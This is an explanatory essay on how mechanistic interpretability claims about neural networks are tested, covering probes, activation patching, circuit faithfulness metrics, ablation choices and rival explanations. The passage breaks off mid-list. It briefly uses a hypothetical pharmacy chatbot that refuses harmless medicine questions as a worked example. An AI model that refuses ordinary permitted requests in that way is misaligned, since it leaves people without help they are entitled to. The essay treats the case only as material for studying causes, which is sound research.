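# What counts as a correct explanation of a model's behaviour, and who decides

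## What does an explanation of a model's behaviour claim?

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain neural networks' behaviour by studying what happens inside them. Its researchers make interpretability claims, which explain a model's behaviour by describing what some internal part of the model does. Examples are "these components carry out the addition" and "this pattern of activity makes the chatbot refuse". The field has no settled rule for when to accept such a claim. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), its researchers do not yet share a formal definition of a mechanistic description, and the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) finds that their methods come with incompatible metrics.

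### How a trained network computes

A neural network is a calculation arranged in layers. The input, such as a sentence or photograph, enters as a list of numbers. Each layer contains many neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing a negative total with zero. The result is the neuron's activation. A neuron with weights 2 and −1 that receives the numbers 3 and 4 has an activation of 2 × 3 − 1 × 4 = 2. If x is the input, aₗ the list of activations in layer l and fₗ the calculation that this layer performs, the network starts from a₀ = x and computes aₗ = fₗ(aₗ₋₁) for each layer. The last list is the output, which in a language model gives a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next.

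Programmers decide how many layers and neurons a network has and how they connect, but an automatic procedure, gradient descent, sets the weights. It compares the network's outputs with the desired ones on many examples and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, separate the architecture that programmers specify from the structure that emerges in training, which interpretability researchers try to uncover.

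Researchers with access to a model can read every weight, measure each activation exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly and change any number partway through the calculation, yet they still do not understand the system. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, call interpretability a "strange science" for this reason. To show why such access is not enough, they describe the "straightforward explanation" of an output, which is a full record of the calculation on one input. The record amounts to a formal proof that the network turns input x into output y, but for a large model it would contain billions of steps of arithmetic and name none of the concepts that the network learned in training. Ayonrinde and Jaburi explain this gap using three levels of analysis from the vision scientist David Marr: the goal that a computation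 serves, the algorithm that achieves it, and the machinery that implements the algorithm. The weights give complete knowledge of the implementation, but someone who asks why a model refused a request usually wants to know about the algorithm or the goal.

Kästner and Crook illustrate the difference with CLIP, a model that matches images with text. If someone sticks a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classifies the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability testing had not predicted this mistake, and a method that highlights the label as the influential part of the picture does not explain why the label outweighs the apple. Researchers who looked inside the model found neurons that respond to both images and text, which made the mistake easy to explain and predict.

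### Neurons, features and circuits

Researchers first looked for meaning in single neurons and sometimes found it. But many neurons are hard to label because they are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several seemingly unrelated things, such as legal citations and the names of fish. The superposition hypothesis is that this happens because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons, using overlapping patterns across many neurons, one for each concept. If this is right, the feature is a better unit of explanation than the neuron. A feature is a pattern of activations that researchers take to stand for one concept.

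The word "feature" causes some confusion. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that researchers use it both for something inside the model and for something in the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle, the internal pattern, from its content, what the pattern is about. A feature as defined above is a vehicle, so two researchers can agree that it exists and still disagree about its content.

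To find features, researchers often train a second network called a sparse autoencoder (SAE). It converts the activations of one of the model's layers into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero, and is trained to reconstruct the original activations from that list. Each entry in the list is a candidate feature. A person can name it by looking at the inputs on which it is active; in automated interpretation, a language model writes and scores the descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that anyone who uses an SAE has already made theoretical assumptions, namely that features are rarely active and that they combine by addition. The resulting set of features is also not unique, because an SAE yields coarser or finer features depending on its settings, a phenomenon known as feature splitting.

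A circuit is a subset of a model's parts and connections that researchers say carries out one behaviour. In one network that classifies photographs, researchers found a circuit for recognising cars that consists of detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies, and their connections to a detector for cars. In language models the parts are often attention heads, which move information between positions in the text. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, mention a circuit of attention heads that identifies the indirect object of a clause, such as "Mary" in "John gave a drink to Mary".

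### How much a claim asserts

Interpretability claims vary widely in strength, but this is often unclear from their wording. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts them with a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, using the example of a chatbot that refuses some requests.

The weakest claim is that a model's activations correlate with refusal. To test this, a researcher collects prompts that the model refused and prompts that it answered, then trains a simple classifier, called a probe, to distinguish the two groups using one layer's activations. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) likens a probe to a thermometer inserted into the network. If the probe succeeds, knowing the activations h changes the probability of refusal y, so p(y | h) ≠ p(y). The researcher can conclude that refusal is decodable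 from this layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, because a network can carry information that it never uses. Hu and colleagues cite models that encode linguistic properties irrelevant to their training task.

To show that a part causes the behaviour, researchers have to change that part. Ablation switches it off or replaces its output with a neutral value, while activation patching replaces its activation with the one it had on another input. If refusals then become rarer, the part affects refusal under the tested conditions. In Pearl's notation, p(y | do(h := h′)) differs from p(y), where "do" marks a value the researcher imposed. Joshi and colleagues warn that this result does not make the part *the* refusal mechanism, and that the effect may vanish on new jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's refusals). The experiment also does not show what the part does. Hu and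 colleagues give a parallel from the zebra finch. Silencing one region of its brain disrupts its song at once, but after permanent damage to a song region the bird recovers. The sudden loss came partly from the shock to downstream regions.

A claim that the model runs a certain algorithm goes further because it also covers the intermediate steps. In a well-known example from 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues studied a small network trained on modular addition (clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2). They concluded that it converts the numbers into angles and combines these with trigonometric identities. This claim predicts the network's intermediate activations, so it could be false even if the network and the proposed algorithm agreed on every sum. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats finding the responsible circuit and interpreting what it computes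 as two phases of research, and a team can complete the first without completing the second.

All of these claims may hold on the inputs that somebody tested and fail on others. Some researchers therefore try to cover every relevant input. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines what this means for a circuit C inside a network G. Let Z contain every input within a small distance of some chosen examples, and hold everything outside the circuit at fixed values α. The circuit is "input-robust" if, for every z in Z,

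‖f_C(z | α) − f_G(z)‖ ≤ δ

This means that for every input in Z, the circuit's output differs from the whole network's output by at most a tolerance δ. Z contains infinitely many inputs, so sampling cannot establish this, and the paper's algorithms are designed to prove it. But the guarantee covers only outputs. It can hold even if nobody has worked out the circuit's algorithm, so a claim can cover a very broad range of inputs and still explain little about how the circuit works.

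Joshi and colleagues complain that researchers often word their claims more strongly than their evidence supports. For example, a label for an SAE feature is typically scored on how well it predicts when the feature will be active on unseen text. That score measures correlation, but the label reads as a statement of what the feature represents in the model. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, require more than correlation before saying that activations represent a property. The activations must carry information about the property, and the model must use that information. The activations must also be capable of misrepresenting an input, so a researcher who patches the information into the activations for an unrelated input should be able to make the model treat that input as having the property.

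### Correct, justified, accepted

People who argue about an interpretability claim may be asking whether it is correct, whether a given person is justified in believing it, or whether the field accepts it. The answer can be yes to one of these questions and no to another, as an invented case shows.

A pharmacy's chatbot refuses some harmless questions about medicines because of a circuit that detects drug names. Mara, an engineer, says so after reading four transcripts, but she has run no tests and her colleagues ignore her. Ben, a careful researcher, ablates several circuits on two thousand prompts and concludes that a different circuit, which detects dosages, is the cause. His software library swaps the labels of the two circuits, which he has no reason to suspect. Two other laboratories repeat his experiment with the same library and get the same result, and the dosage explanation becomes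 the standard one. Ben's explanation is well justified and widely accepted, but Mara's is correct, even though she has no good reason to believe it and hardly anyone agrees with her. When somebody finds the bug two years later, Ben loses his justification and other researchers abandon his explanation, although the cause of the refusals has been the same throughout.

Whether a belief is justified depends on who holds it. Someone who reads Ben's paper but never examines the model takes his word for the result, and philosophers disagree about whether a person can know something that way. Science could hardly function without such trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2002) observes that researchers check only some results by repeating the experiment and accept many others on trust. A researcher's sincere conviction can't replace a check,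 since the advocates of cold fusion were convinced that they had produced it, but attempts at replication failed.

### What makes a claim correct

The story of Mara and Ben assumes that the chatbot contained a definite mechanism all along, whatever anyone thought about it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend a similar assumption, which they call the Explanatory View. They argue that a network that copes well with unfamiliar inputs has picked up regularities from its training data, and that the internal structures capturing those regularities are an implicit explanation of its outputs, which researchers can extract. They call the idealised version of this explanation the ur-explanation. A researcher's account is "explanatorily faithful" to the extent that it matches the ur-explanation. The activations sᵢ that the account predicts at each layer i should closely match the model's actual activations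 xᵢ over some range of inputs. This is stricter than behavioural faithfulness, which requires only the same outputs. For example, two pupils may both answer 56 when asked for 7 × 8, one from memory and the other by repeated addition. An account based on repeated addition matches both pupils' answers but correctly describes only the second pupil's method.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi base their case for a real target on the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories were not roughly true. They argue that a network's success on new data would likewise be miraculous if its representations corresponded to nothing in the world. They also argue that if a researcher's account correctly predicts the activations layer by layer, and the activations behave as representations under intervention, it would be miraculous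 if the account had nothing to do with the ur-explanation. They conclude that ur-explanations are well defined and unique. Uniqueness is harder to establish this way, because an account's success does not rule out a rival that predicts just as well. Matching activations is also not enough for a good explanation, since the full record of the calculation matches them perfectly but is useless. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also want explanations to be compact and illuminating.

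Ayonrinde and Jaburi also concede that the *best* explanation for a person depends on the concepts that person already has and what they mean to do. They quote Dmitry Vaintrob's maxim that there is "only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision". This is compatible with their realism if the network determines the answer to whatever question the interpreter chooses. It is uncertain whether humans could always grasp the answer. They conjecture that humans could grasp most or all of what matters, but leave the arguments to future work.

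Other writers focus on the user's purposes. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) distinguishes the correct answer to a why-question from a good answer for a particular audience. For example, a moderately accurate account of evolution may serve a kindergartner better than a perfect one. *A Communication-First Account of Explanation* (2025) defines a good explanation as one that helps the listener achieve their goals. Páez (2020) argues in *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* that nobody can give strictly true explanations of many machine-learning models, so we should relax that requirement and aim for understanding among the people concerned.

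Within mechanistic interpretability, Williams and colleagues reject what they call the "One True Decomposition" of a network. Life scientists study ecosystems, organisms, cells and molecules without asking which level is the real one, and feature splitting looks like a defect only to someone who expects a single correct set of features. Williams and colleagues would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention in a given line of research. An account that wrongly predicts the effect of an ablation would still fail that standard. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team similarly gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal and began to measure progress on objective tasks tied to AI safety. The team was choosing what to work on, though, and one can follow its advice while believing that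 every network has a single true explanation. William James went further and held that truth itself "is only the expedient in the way of our thinking", as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* quotes him.

On the remaining view, a correct claim is one that a competent community would accept after thorough criticism. The best-known early version comes from the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who described truth as the opinion "fated to be ultimately agreed to by all who investigate". This demands much more than acceptance today. The field's endorsement of Ben's result would not make it correct, because critics had not yet examined the software. John Stuart Mill and Karl Popper also gave criticism a central role. Mill argued that individual minds are fallible and that discussion improves their beliefs and reasons, while Popper argued that criticism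 weeds out false theories. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two possible readings of Peirce. He may have meant that truth depends on the agreement of inquirers, in which case there is no fact about the chatbot beyond what they would finally settle on. Or he may have meant that reality eventually brings inquirers to agree. A realist can accept the second reading and treat agreement as a sign that a claim is correct.

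## Which tests can show that an explanation is right?

An interpretability claim usually implies predictions about what a model will do if researchers change something inside it. They can test these predictions by experiment, and the result doesn't depend on how convincing anyone finds the explanation. But researchers choose which changes to make and how to score the outcome, and those choices can alter the result considerably.

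### Swapping one activation

Suppose a language model correctly completes "2 × (3 + 5) =" with 16, and a researcher thinks that one part of the model stores the inner sum, 8. She can test this with activation patching. She runs the model on another problem, "3 × (2 + 1) =", whose inner sum is 3, and records the part's activation. Then she runs the original problem again, but replaces the part's activation with the recorded one and lets the rest of the calculation continue. If the part stores the inner sum, the model should now multiply 2 by 3 instead of 8 and answer 6.

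This is a demanding prediction because 6 is not the answer to either problem, and rival hypotheses predict other numbers. If the model does not use the part, the answer should stay at 16. If the part stores the final answer, the model should output 9, and if it stores the number outside the brackets, the model should output 3 × 8 = 24. A poor choice of problems would spoil the test. If the second problem were 2 × (2 + 1) = 6, the model should output 6 whether the part stores the inner sum or the final answer.

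One success could be luck, so researchers repeat the swap on many pairs of problems and calculate the interchange intervention accuracy:

accuracy = (swaps that give the predicted output) / (all swaps)

If 920 out of 1,000 swaps come out as predicted, the accuracy is 0.92. Researchers also need a baseline, such as the same procedure's accuracy on an untrained network. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025) add in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* that the score measures only outputs, so it does not directly confirm that the model's internal representations match the hypothesis.

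### Scoring a circuit

Researchers usually test a circuit by ablating everything outside it and checking whether the circuit still produces the behaviour. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) introduced three criteria that later papers still use: faithfulness, completeness and minimality. It applied them to the indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. After "When Mary and John went for a walk, John gave an apple to", the model should predict "Mary". The paper measured the logit difference, the model's raw score for the right name minus its raw score for the wrong one.

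A circuit is faithful if it performs about as well as the whole model. The model's average logit difference was 3.56 and the circuit's was 0.46 lower, so the circuit achieved 87% of the model's performance.

Faithfulness is not enough, because a model may have spare parts. Imagine that it runs two identical circuits side by side and needs only one of them. A researcher who finds one circuit will get a perfect faithfulness score and miss half of the mechanism. Completeness is meant to catch this. The researcher removes the same set of parts, K, from the circuit C and from the whole model M, and compares their performance F:

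|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

This difference should be small for every possible K. In the imagined case, it is large when K is the entire circuit the researcher found, because removing K leaves C empty while M still works. Something similar happened in GPT-2, where removing all the attention heads that copy the correct name to the output reduced performance by only 5%, because other heads took over. There were too many sets K to try them all. Random sets and groups of similar heads gave small differences, but a search for the worst sets found differences of up to 3.09, almost as large as the model's whole score. So the circuit was faithful on average but failed a strict test of completeness.

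Minimality means the circuit has no unnecessary parts. For each part, the researchers looked for a set of other parts whose removal revealed that part's contribution. Every head contributed at least 1% of the original logit difference, though some contributed only slightly more.

Many papers now express faithfulness as a ratio. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) uses this version:

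faithfulness = (circuit score − ablated score) / (full score − ablated score)

The ablated score is the score after the entire model is ablated, and subtracting it means that faithfulness counts only what the circuit adds. If the full model scores 4.0, the ablated model 0.5 and the circuit 3.5, the faithfulness is (3.5 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 0.86. The same paper measures completeness by ablating only the circuit. If the rest of the model then scores 0.7, the ratio is 0.2 / 3.5 = 0.06, close to the ideal of 0. This test is simpler than the search through sets K, so completeness results in two papers may come from different experiments.

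The faithfulness ratio can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit and 0.07 for another. A circuit can score above 1 if the ablated parts normally work against the right answer, as a few heads in GPT-2 do. The whole network always scores exactly 1, so a circuit's score means little without its size.

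The forum post *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* warns that these criteria, though reasonable in words, can give counter-intuitive results as formulas. One reason is that scores are averaged across prompts. If a model scores 4 on each of two prompts and a circuit scores 8 and 0, both average 4, although the circuit matches the model on neither prompt. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) therefore looked for the inputs on which three published circuits differed most from the full model. Two of the circuits, including the indirect-object circuit, behaved differently from the model even on ordinary prompts from the task they were supposed to explain.

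### Testing the steps of an algorithm

A faithful circuit shows where a computation happens. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, proposed causal scrubbing in 2022 to test claims about what each part computes. The method replaces activations with others that should make no difference if the explanation is right. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, give the example of a part that supposedly detects whether a number is even. If that is all it does, replacing its activation for one even number with its activation for another should not change the output.

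In the arithmetic example, a researcher could take the part's activation from 7 × (6 + 2), where the inner sum is also 8, and insert it while the model computes 2 × (3 + 5). The answer should still be 16. If it changes to 56, the part also carries the number outside the brackets, and the explanation is incomplete. Causal scrubbing applies this reasoning to the whole network at once, and also replaces the activations of parts that are irrelevant according to the explanation.

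Few explanations of realistic models could pass causal scrubbing. The method follows each path from input to output separately, and Miller and colleagues note that the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so the full test is often impractical. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) studied models that should be unusually easy to explain, because training had left them with few connections. Its circuits still did not do well by the standard of causal scrubbing. They withstood having irrelevant parts replaced with their average activation much more easily than with activations from random text, and the paper used the easier test.

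Palumbo and colleagues take a different approach, borrowed from the analysis of computer programs. They treat an explanation as a program that runs alongside the model, with one step for each stage of the model's calculation. The researcher must also supply translations in both directions. One, α, converts activations into the program's symbols, such as "inner sum = 8", and the other, γ, converts symbols back into activations. The explanation is valid if four conditions, which they call axioms, hold for every step i:

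- When the program and the model both run from the start to step i, their intermediate results agree.
- When step i of the program starts from the model's own previous result, it agrees with the model's next result.
- The model's output stays the same if the program replaces all of the model's steps up to i.
- The model's output stays the same if the program replaces only step i.

Each condition may fail on a small share of inputs, ε. For example, the first says that

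Pr[αᵢ(model's state after step i) = program's state after step i] ≥ 1 − ε

A researcher can estimate ε by counting failures on test inputs. If 10 out of 1,000 inputs fail, the estimate is 1%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

Sequences of steps need testing as well as single steps, because errors can accumulate. If each of 20 steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the errors could in the worst case fall on different inputs and spoil every answer. Palumbo and colleagues note that Neel Nanda's study of modular addition tested each step of its explanation but not sequences of steps. They ran the missing tests on that model and also explained a small transformer that decides whether a logical formula can be true. The formulas had ten clauses and at most five variables, and the model was right 99.76% of the time. According to their explanation, its first layers divide the formula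 into clauses and the later ones try out combinations of true and false values for the variables. Five variables allow only 2⁵ = 32 combinations. They report that both explanations satisfy the axioms. They regard the axioms as necessary but perhaps not sufficient, and leave out whether a human can understand the program, which they consider subjective.

### Statistical tests

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned the criteria for circuits into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Two came from transformers whose weights implement a known program, and researchers had discovered the other four in trained models. One of those four, the induction circuit, continues repeated sequences, for example by completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". The others identify indirect objects, choose a plausible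 end date for an event ("The war lasted from the year 1973 to the year 19…"), and fill in variable names in a docstring, the description attached to a Python function.

They began with three strict tests. For equivalence, they counted how often the circuit scored higher than the full model. If the two are equivalent, this should happen about half the time, and the test allowed anything between 40% and 60%. For independence, they removed the circuit and compared the performance of the rest of the model with that of the full model. If the circuit is fully responsible for the behaviour, the two should be statistically unrelated. For minimality, they added random connections to the circuit and measured the effect of removing one. A connection in the original circuit is unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than removing one of these random additions.

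Both circuits with known programs passed all three tests, but none of the four discovered circuits passed the equivalence test. The induction circuit passed the other two tests, the docstring circuit passed only minimality, and the indirect-object and date circuits passed none. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the date circuit, with little effect on faithfulness.

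Yet the same circuits did well against random ones. The indirect-object and date circuits were significantly more faithful than random circuits that included 90% of the model. Such comparisons have become common. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), for example, compared each of its 75 circuits with 100 random sets of connections of the same size, and every circuit outperformed its random sets. This shows that a circuit is better than chance, but it is weak evidence for anything more, since circuits that failed every strict test also beat random ones.

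Failing the equivalence or independence test is more informative than passing it. A circuit passes if the data does not reveal a difference, which is more likely when there is little data. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss a real difference.

### Proofs about a model's accuracy

All of these experiments rely on samples of inputs. Another approach, called compact proofs, tests an explanation by using it to prove something about the model on every input. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the procedure. A researcher writes a program, the verifier, that takes the model's weights and the explanation and returns a lower bound on the model's accuracy. The bound must hold in the worst case, so it is valid even if the explanation is wrong. The explanation helps by identifying calculations the verifier can skip.

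*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) used explanations of small transformers that pick the largest of several numbers to prove lower bounds on their accuracy. Running such a model on every input always proves its accuracy, but this is slow because four numbers between 0 and 63 give 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs. At the other extreme, a bound of "at least 0%" needs no calculation but is uninformative. Suppose the model works by attending most strongly to the largest number and copying it to the output. A verifier can then check how strongly the model attends to each possible number and how well it copies, and allow for the worst effect the rest of the model could have. This takes far less calculation than 17 million runs.

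A good explanation therefore permits a short proof with a tight bound, one close to the model's true accuracy. If a model is right 99% of the time, an explanation that yields a proof of at least 95% accuracy has captured more of what the model does than one that yields a proof of at least 40% with the same amount of calculation. The paper found that the tightness of the bound could be used to grade an explanation's faithfulness.

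A loose bound doesn't refute an explanation, though. Trained networks contain many small, irregular effects that no simple explanation covers. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 points and four such effects can each shift the result by up to 1 point. They may nearly always cancel out, but the verifier has to assume they could add up to 4 and reverse the answer. The paper identifies this accumulation of errors as a key obstacle. It dealt only with one-layer models on a toy task, and its proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into how those models work. It suggests that future research might relax the worst-case requirement and accept guarantees about typical inputs.

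### Matching claims to evidence

Judea Pearl divides causal evidence into three levels: association, intervention and counterfactual. Joshi and colleagues argue that evidence at one level does not justify a claim at a higher one.

| Evidence | Level | Strongest claim it supports |
|---|---|---|
| A probe predicts a text's sentiment from layer 12 with 92% accuracy | Association | Sentiment is decodable from layer 12 |
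| A label predicts when an SAE feature is active | Association | The label distinguishes texts that activate the feature from texts that don't |
| Ablating a circuit changes the model's answers | Intervention | The circuit affects the answers on the tested prompts, under this kind of ablation |
| Swaps between arithmetic problems give the predicted answers | Intervention | On the tested pairs, changing this part alters the answer as changing a stored inner sum would |
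| An analysis of one particular run establishes what would have happened otherwise | Counterfactual | On this prompt, a different activation would have changed the output |

Counterfactual claims concern a single case. If someone tricks a chatbot into giving dangerous advice, a safety team may want to know whether a different activation would have made it refuse the same prompt. Joshi and colleagues say that patching alone cannot settle this, because one also needs a model of which other factors stay fixed. That is debatable for neural networks, because researchers can rerun the prompt with the same weights and change only one activation, which seems to answer the question directly. Joshi and colleagues themselves leave open when patching and counterfactual reasoning coincide. They are also inconsistent about causal scrubbing, which they class as counterfactual in their tables but cite elsewhere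 as a source of interventional evidence.

Even if a test succeeds with one group of parts, that group may not be *the* mechanism, because other groups may do the same job. Researchers can partly address this by running the experiment in both directions. They put the original activations into a run on an altered prompt to see whether this restores the behaviour, and put the altered activations into the original run to see whether this destroys it.

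Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers to find out how often researchers overstate their results. The wording of 53.5% of the claims could suggest a higher level of evidence than the method provided. Most of these were off by one level, as when a paper described a patching result with a word like "encodes". The estimate is rough because language models did most of the classification and agreed only moderately with one another, and because the share drops to 47% if one excuses conventional phrases such as "the circuit". It also measures only wording, so a badly worded claim may still be true.

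### How the choice of ablation changes the score

Even a modest claim about a circuit depends on how researchers switch off the rest of the model. They can set activations to zero, but *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to treat zero as neutral for the model. Mean ablation replaces an activation with its average over a set of prompts. Resample ablation, a form of activation patching, replaces it with the activation from another prompt.

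Miller and colleagues showed in 2024 how much the design of an ablation experiment matters. They identified six design choices, including the replacement value, whether to ablate whole parts or only the connections between them, and whether to do so at every position in the text. No two of the seven earlier studies they examined had made the same choices. They then retested three published circuits under different conditions.

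The original researchers got the score of 87% for the indirect-object circuit by ablating the attention heads outside it, but they had described the circuit as a set of heads *and* connections. Miller and colleagues report in their forum summary, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, that the score rose to nearly 150% when they instead ablated all the connections outside the circuit. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, and so did ablating at every position in the text. Scores for individual prompts varied enormously, and a few were above 10,000%.

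The score even depended on whether the averaging came before or after the division. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 100%. Calculating a percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The original study used the first method, and the second gave substantially higher scores.

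The docstring circuit originally chose the right variable name on 58% of prompts, compared with 56% for the full model. Its score fell sharply when Miller and colleagues kept the circuit only at the text positions its discoverers had specified. The third circuit recalls whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Its discoverers used mean ablation. Under resample ablation its accuracy fell to zero, because the replacement activations came from an athlete in a different sport and pushed the model towards that sport. A model with every activation ablated scored 33% under mean ablation, the rate expected from guessing, and 0% under resample ablation. Miller and colleagues do not think this refutes the original study, which looked for where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have found the full circuit.

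They conclude that the ablation partly defines the task. In the indirect-object example, zero ablation also destroys the information that the next word should be a name, so a circuit can pass only if it includes the parts that work this out. Mean ablation over similar sentences preserves that information, so the circuit only has to choose between the names. Both tasks are reasonable to study, but a different circuit is correct for each. In a comment on the forum post, a reader pointed out that averaging over ordinary web text should have much the same effect as using zeros, and the person who replied agreed. So "mean ablation" is ambiguous unless researchers say which texts they averaged over.

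On this view, researchers who describe a circuit as a set of connections make a mistake if they ablate anything other than connections. But there is often no single correct replacement value, because the choice depends on the question. A study can accurately report 87% under a stated method without measuring how much of the model's behaviour the circuit explains in general.

Other researchers have confirmed that a test's result can depend on how it is run. Shi and colleagues found that, with a form of resample ablation, removing the indirect-object or date circuit did more damage than removing the entire model. This odd result disappeared with zero ablation. Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, warn that the ranking of a model's most important parts can reverse if researchers measure probabilities instead of raw scores.

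One proposed solution is to choose the replacement value by a rule. In *Optimal Ablation For Interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) replace a part's output with the constant that least harms the model's performance, and report that this identifies the parts involved in recalling facts better than earlier methods. The rule makes the choice less arbitrary, but the test still measures only how well the model could perform if that part's output were the same for every input.

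More often, researchers repeat an experiment with several kinds of ablation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* ran its main experiments with zero ablation, then repeated them with mean ablation. Sometimes the choice makes no difference. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studied a model that had picked up from examples that it should add one to every sum. Ablating certain attention heads reduced these off-by-one answers to 0% and restored ordinary addition to 100%, whether the researchers used zeros, averages or values specific to each prompt. Such agreement makes it unlikely that the replacement value caused the effect.

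Results still depend on the ablation method. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) found docstring circuits in several newer models using resample ablation, then tested them with mean ablation. At the same setting, the circuit in one Llama model still scored 0.92, but the circuit in a larger Llama model scored 0.00. Circuits that still scored well after the change generally included most of the network, which suggests that the choice of method matters more as researchers ablate more of the model. The paper therefore used the same ablation in all its comparisons of circuit size, and notes that its circuits may not work if everything else is set to zero.

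## Can wrong or rival explanations pass the same tests?

Passing a test supports an explanation only if rival explanations would probably have failed it. In interpretability, rivals often pass too. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data and the assumptions of the analysis allow it only one value. Someone who knows only that two numbers add up to 10 cannot identify either number, and checking the sum again will not help. An explanation of a model is likewise non-identifiable if others fit all the evidence equally well.

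### Searching a tiny network for every explanation

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough to list the possible explanations and test each one. Their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. An explanation had to describe an algorithm built from logic gates, such as AND and OR, and locate each gate in the network.

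Researchers usually look for such explanations in one of two ways, and Méloux and colleagues tried both. The first is to find a circuit and then interpret it. They ran every possible circuit on its own, with the rest of the network removed, and 85 circuits computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for gates that matched the activations of the neurons in each circuit. A neuron can match more than one gate. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when one input is 1, and 2 when both are. If any activation above 0.5 counts as "on", the neuron is an OR gate, but if the cut-off is 1.5, it is an AND gate. Méloux and colleagues kept every interpretation that was consistent throughout the circuit. They found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. (A diagram in the paper gives 25 instead, but 45,543 agrees with the other numbers.)

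The second way is to start with an algorithm and look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues chose two algorithms for XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1. The other checks whether only the first input is 1 or only the second is. The researchers tried to match each algorithm's intermediate values to groups of neurons and tested every match with interchange interventions. They found 159 matches with 100% accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

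Uniqueness therefore failed in four ways:

- Several circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly.
- A single circuit had several consistent interpretations.
- Several algorithms matched the network perfectly under intervention.
- A single algorithm matched the network in several different places.

The 85 circuits do not all conflict, since a working circuit usually still works with a harmless extra connection, and the search did not require circuits to be minimal or complete. It is more worrying that both algorithms got perfect scores on a test that researchers use to tell such algorithms apart. The two go through different intermediate steps, so at most one of them describes how the network reaches its answer, unless the network runs both in parallel.

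As the number of neurons per hidden layer increased from two to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 for the circuit-first method and from 8 to 3,700 for the algorithm-first method, excluding networks where the search found none. The circuit counts are underestimates, because the search skipped the largest circuits to save time. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a set of neurons, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks that had to compute several gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

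Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could not search the whole network, but they found 3,209 circuits that worked perfectly in its last few layers alone. They accept that large language models may behave differently from these toy networks, but think anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

### Matching any algorithm to any network

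In larger models, a quantity such as the inner sum in "2 × (3 + 5)" may be spread over many neurons. To test whether a layer stores it, researchers train an alignment map, φ, which converts the layer's activations h into a new list of numbers φ(h) of the same length. One part of the new list is supposed to hold the inner sum. The researchers swap that part between two problems, convert the list back into activations with the reverse map φ⁻¹, and let the model finish its calculation. In the best-known version, distributed alignment search, φ is a rotation, which changes only the axes along which one measures the activations. Gradient descent adjusts the rotation to make as many swaps as possible give the predicted answer.

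Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if φ can be any reversible function, however complicated. They proved that any algorithm for a task can then be matched perfectly to any network, under five assumptions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- For every possible output, each layer has some pattern of activations that would produce it.
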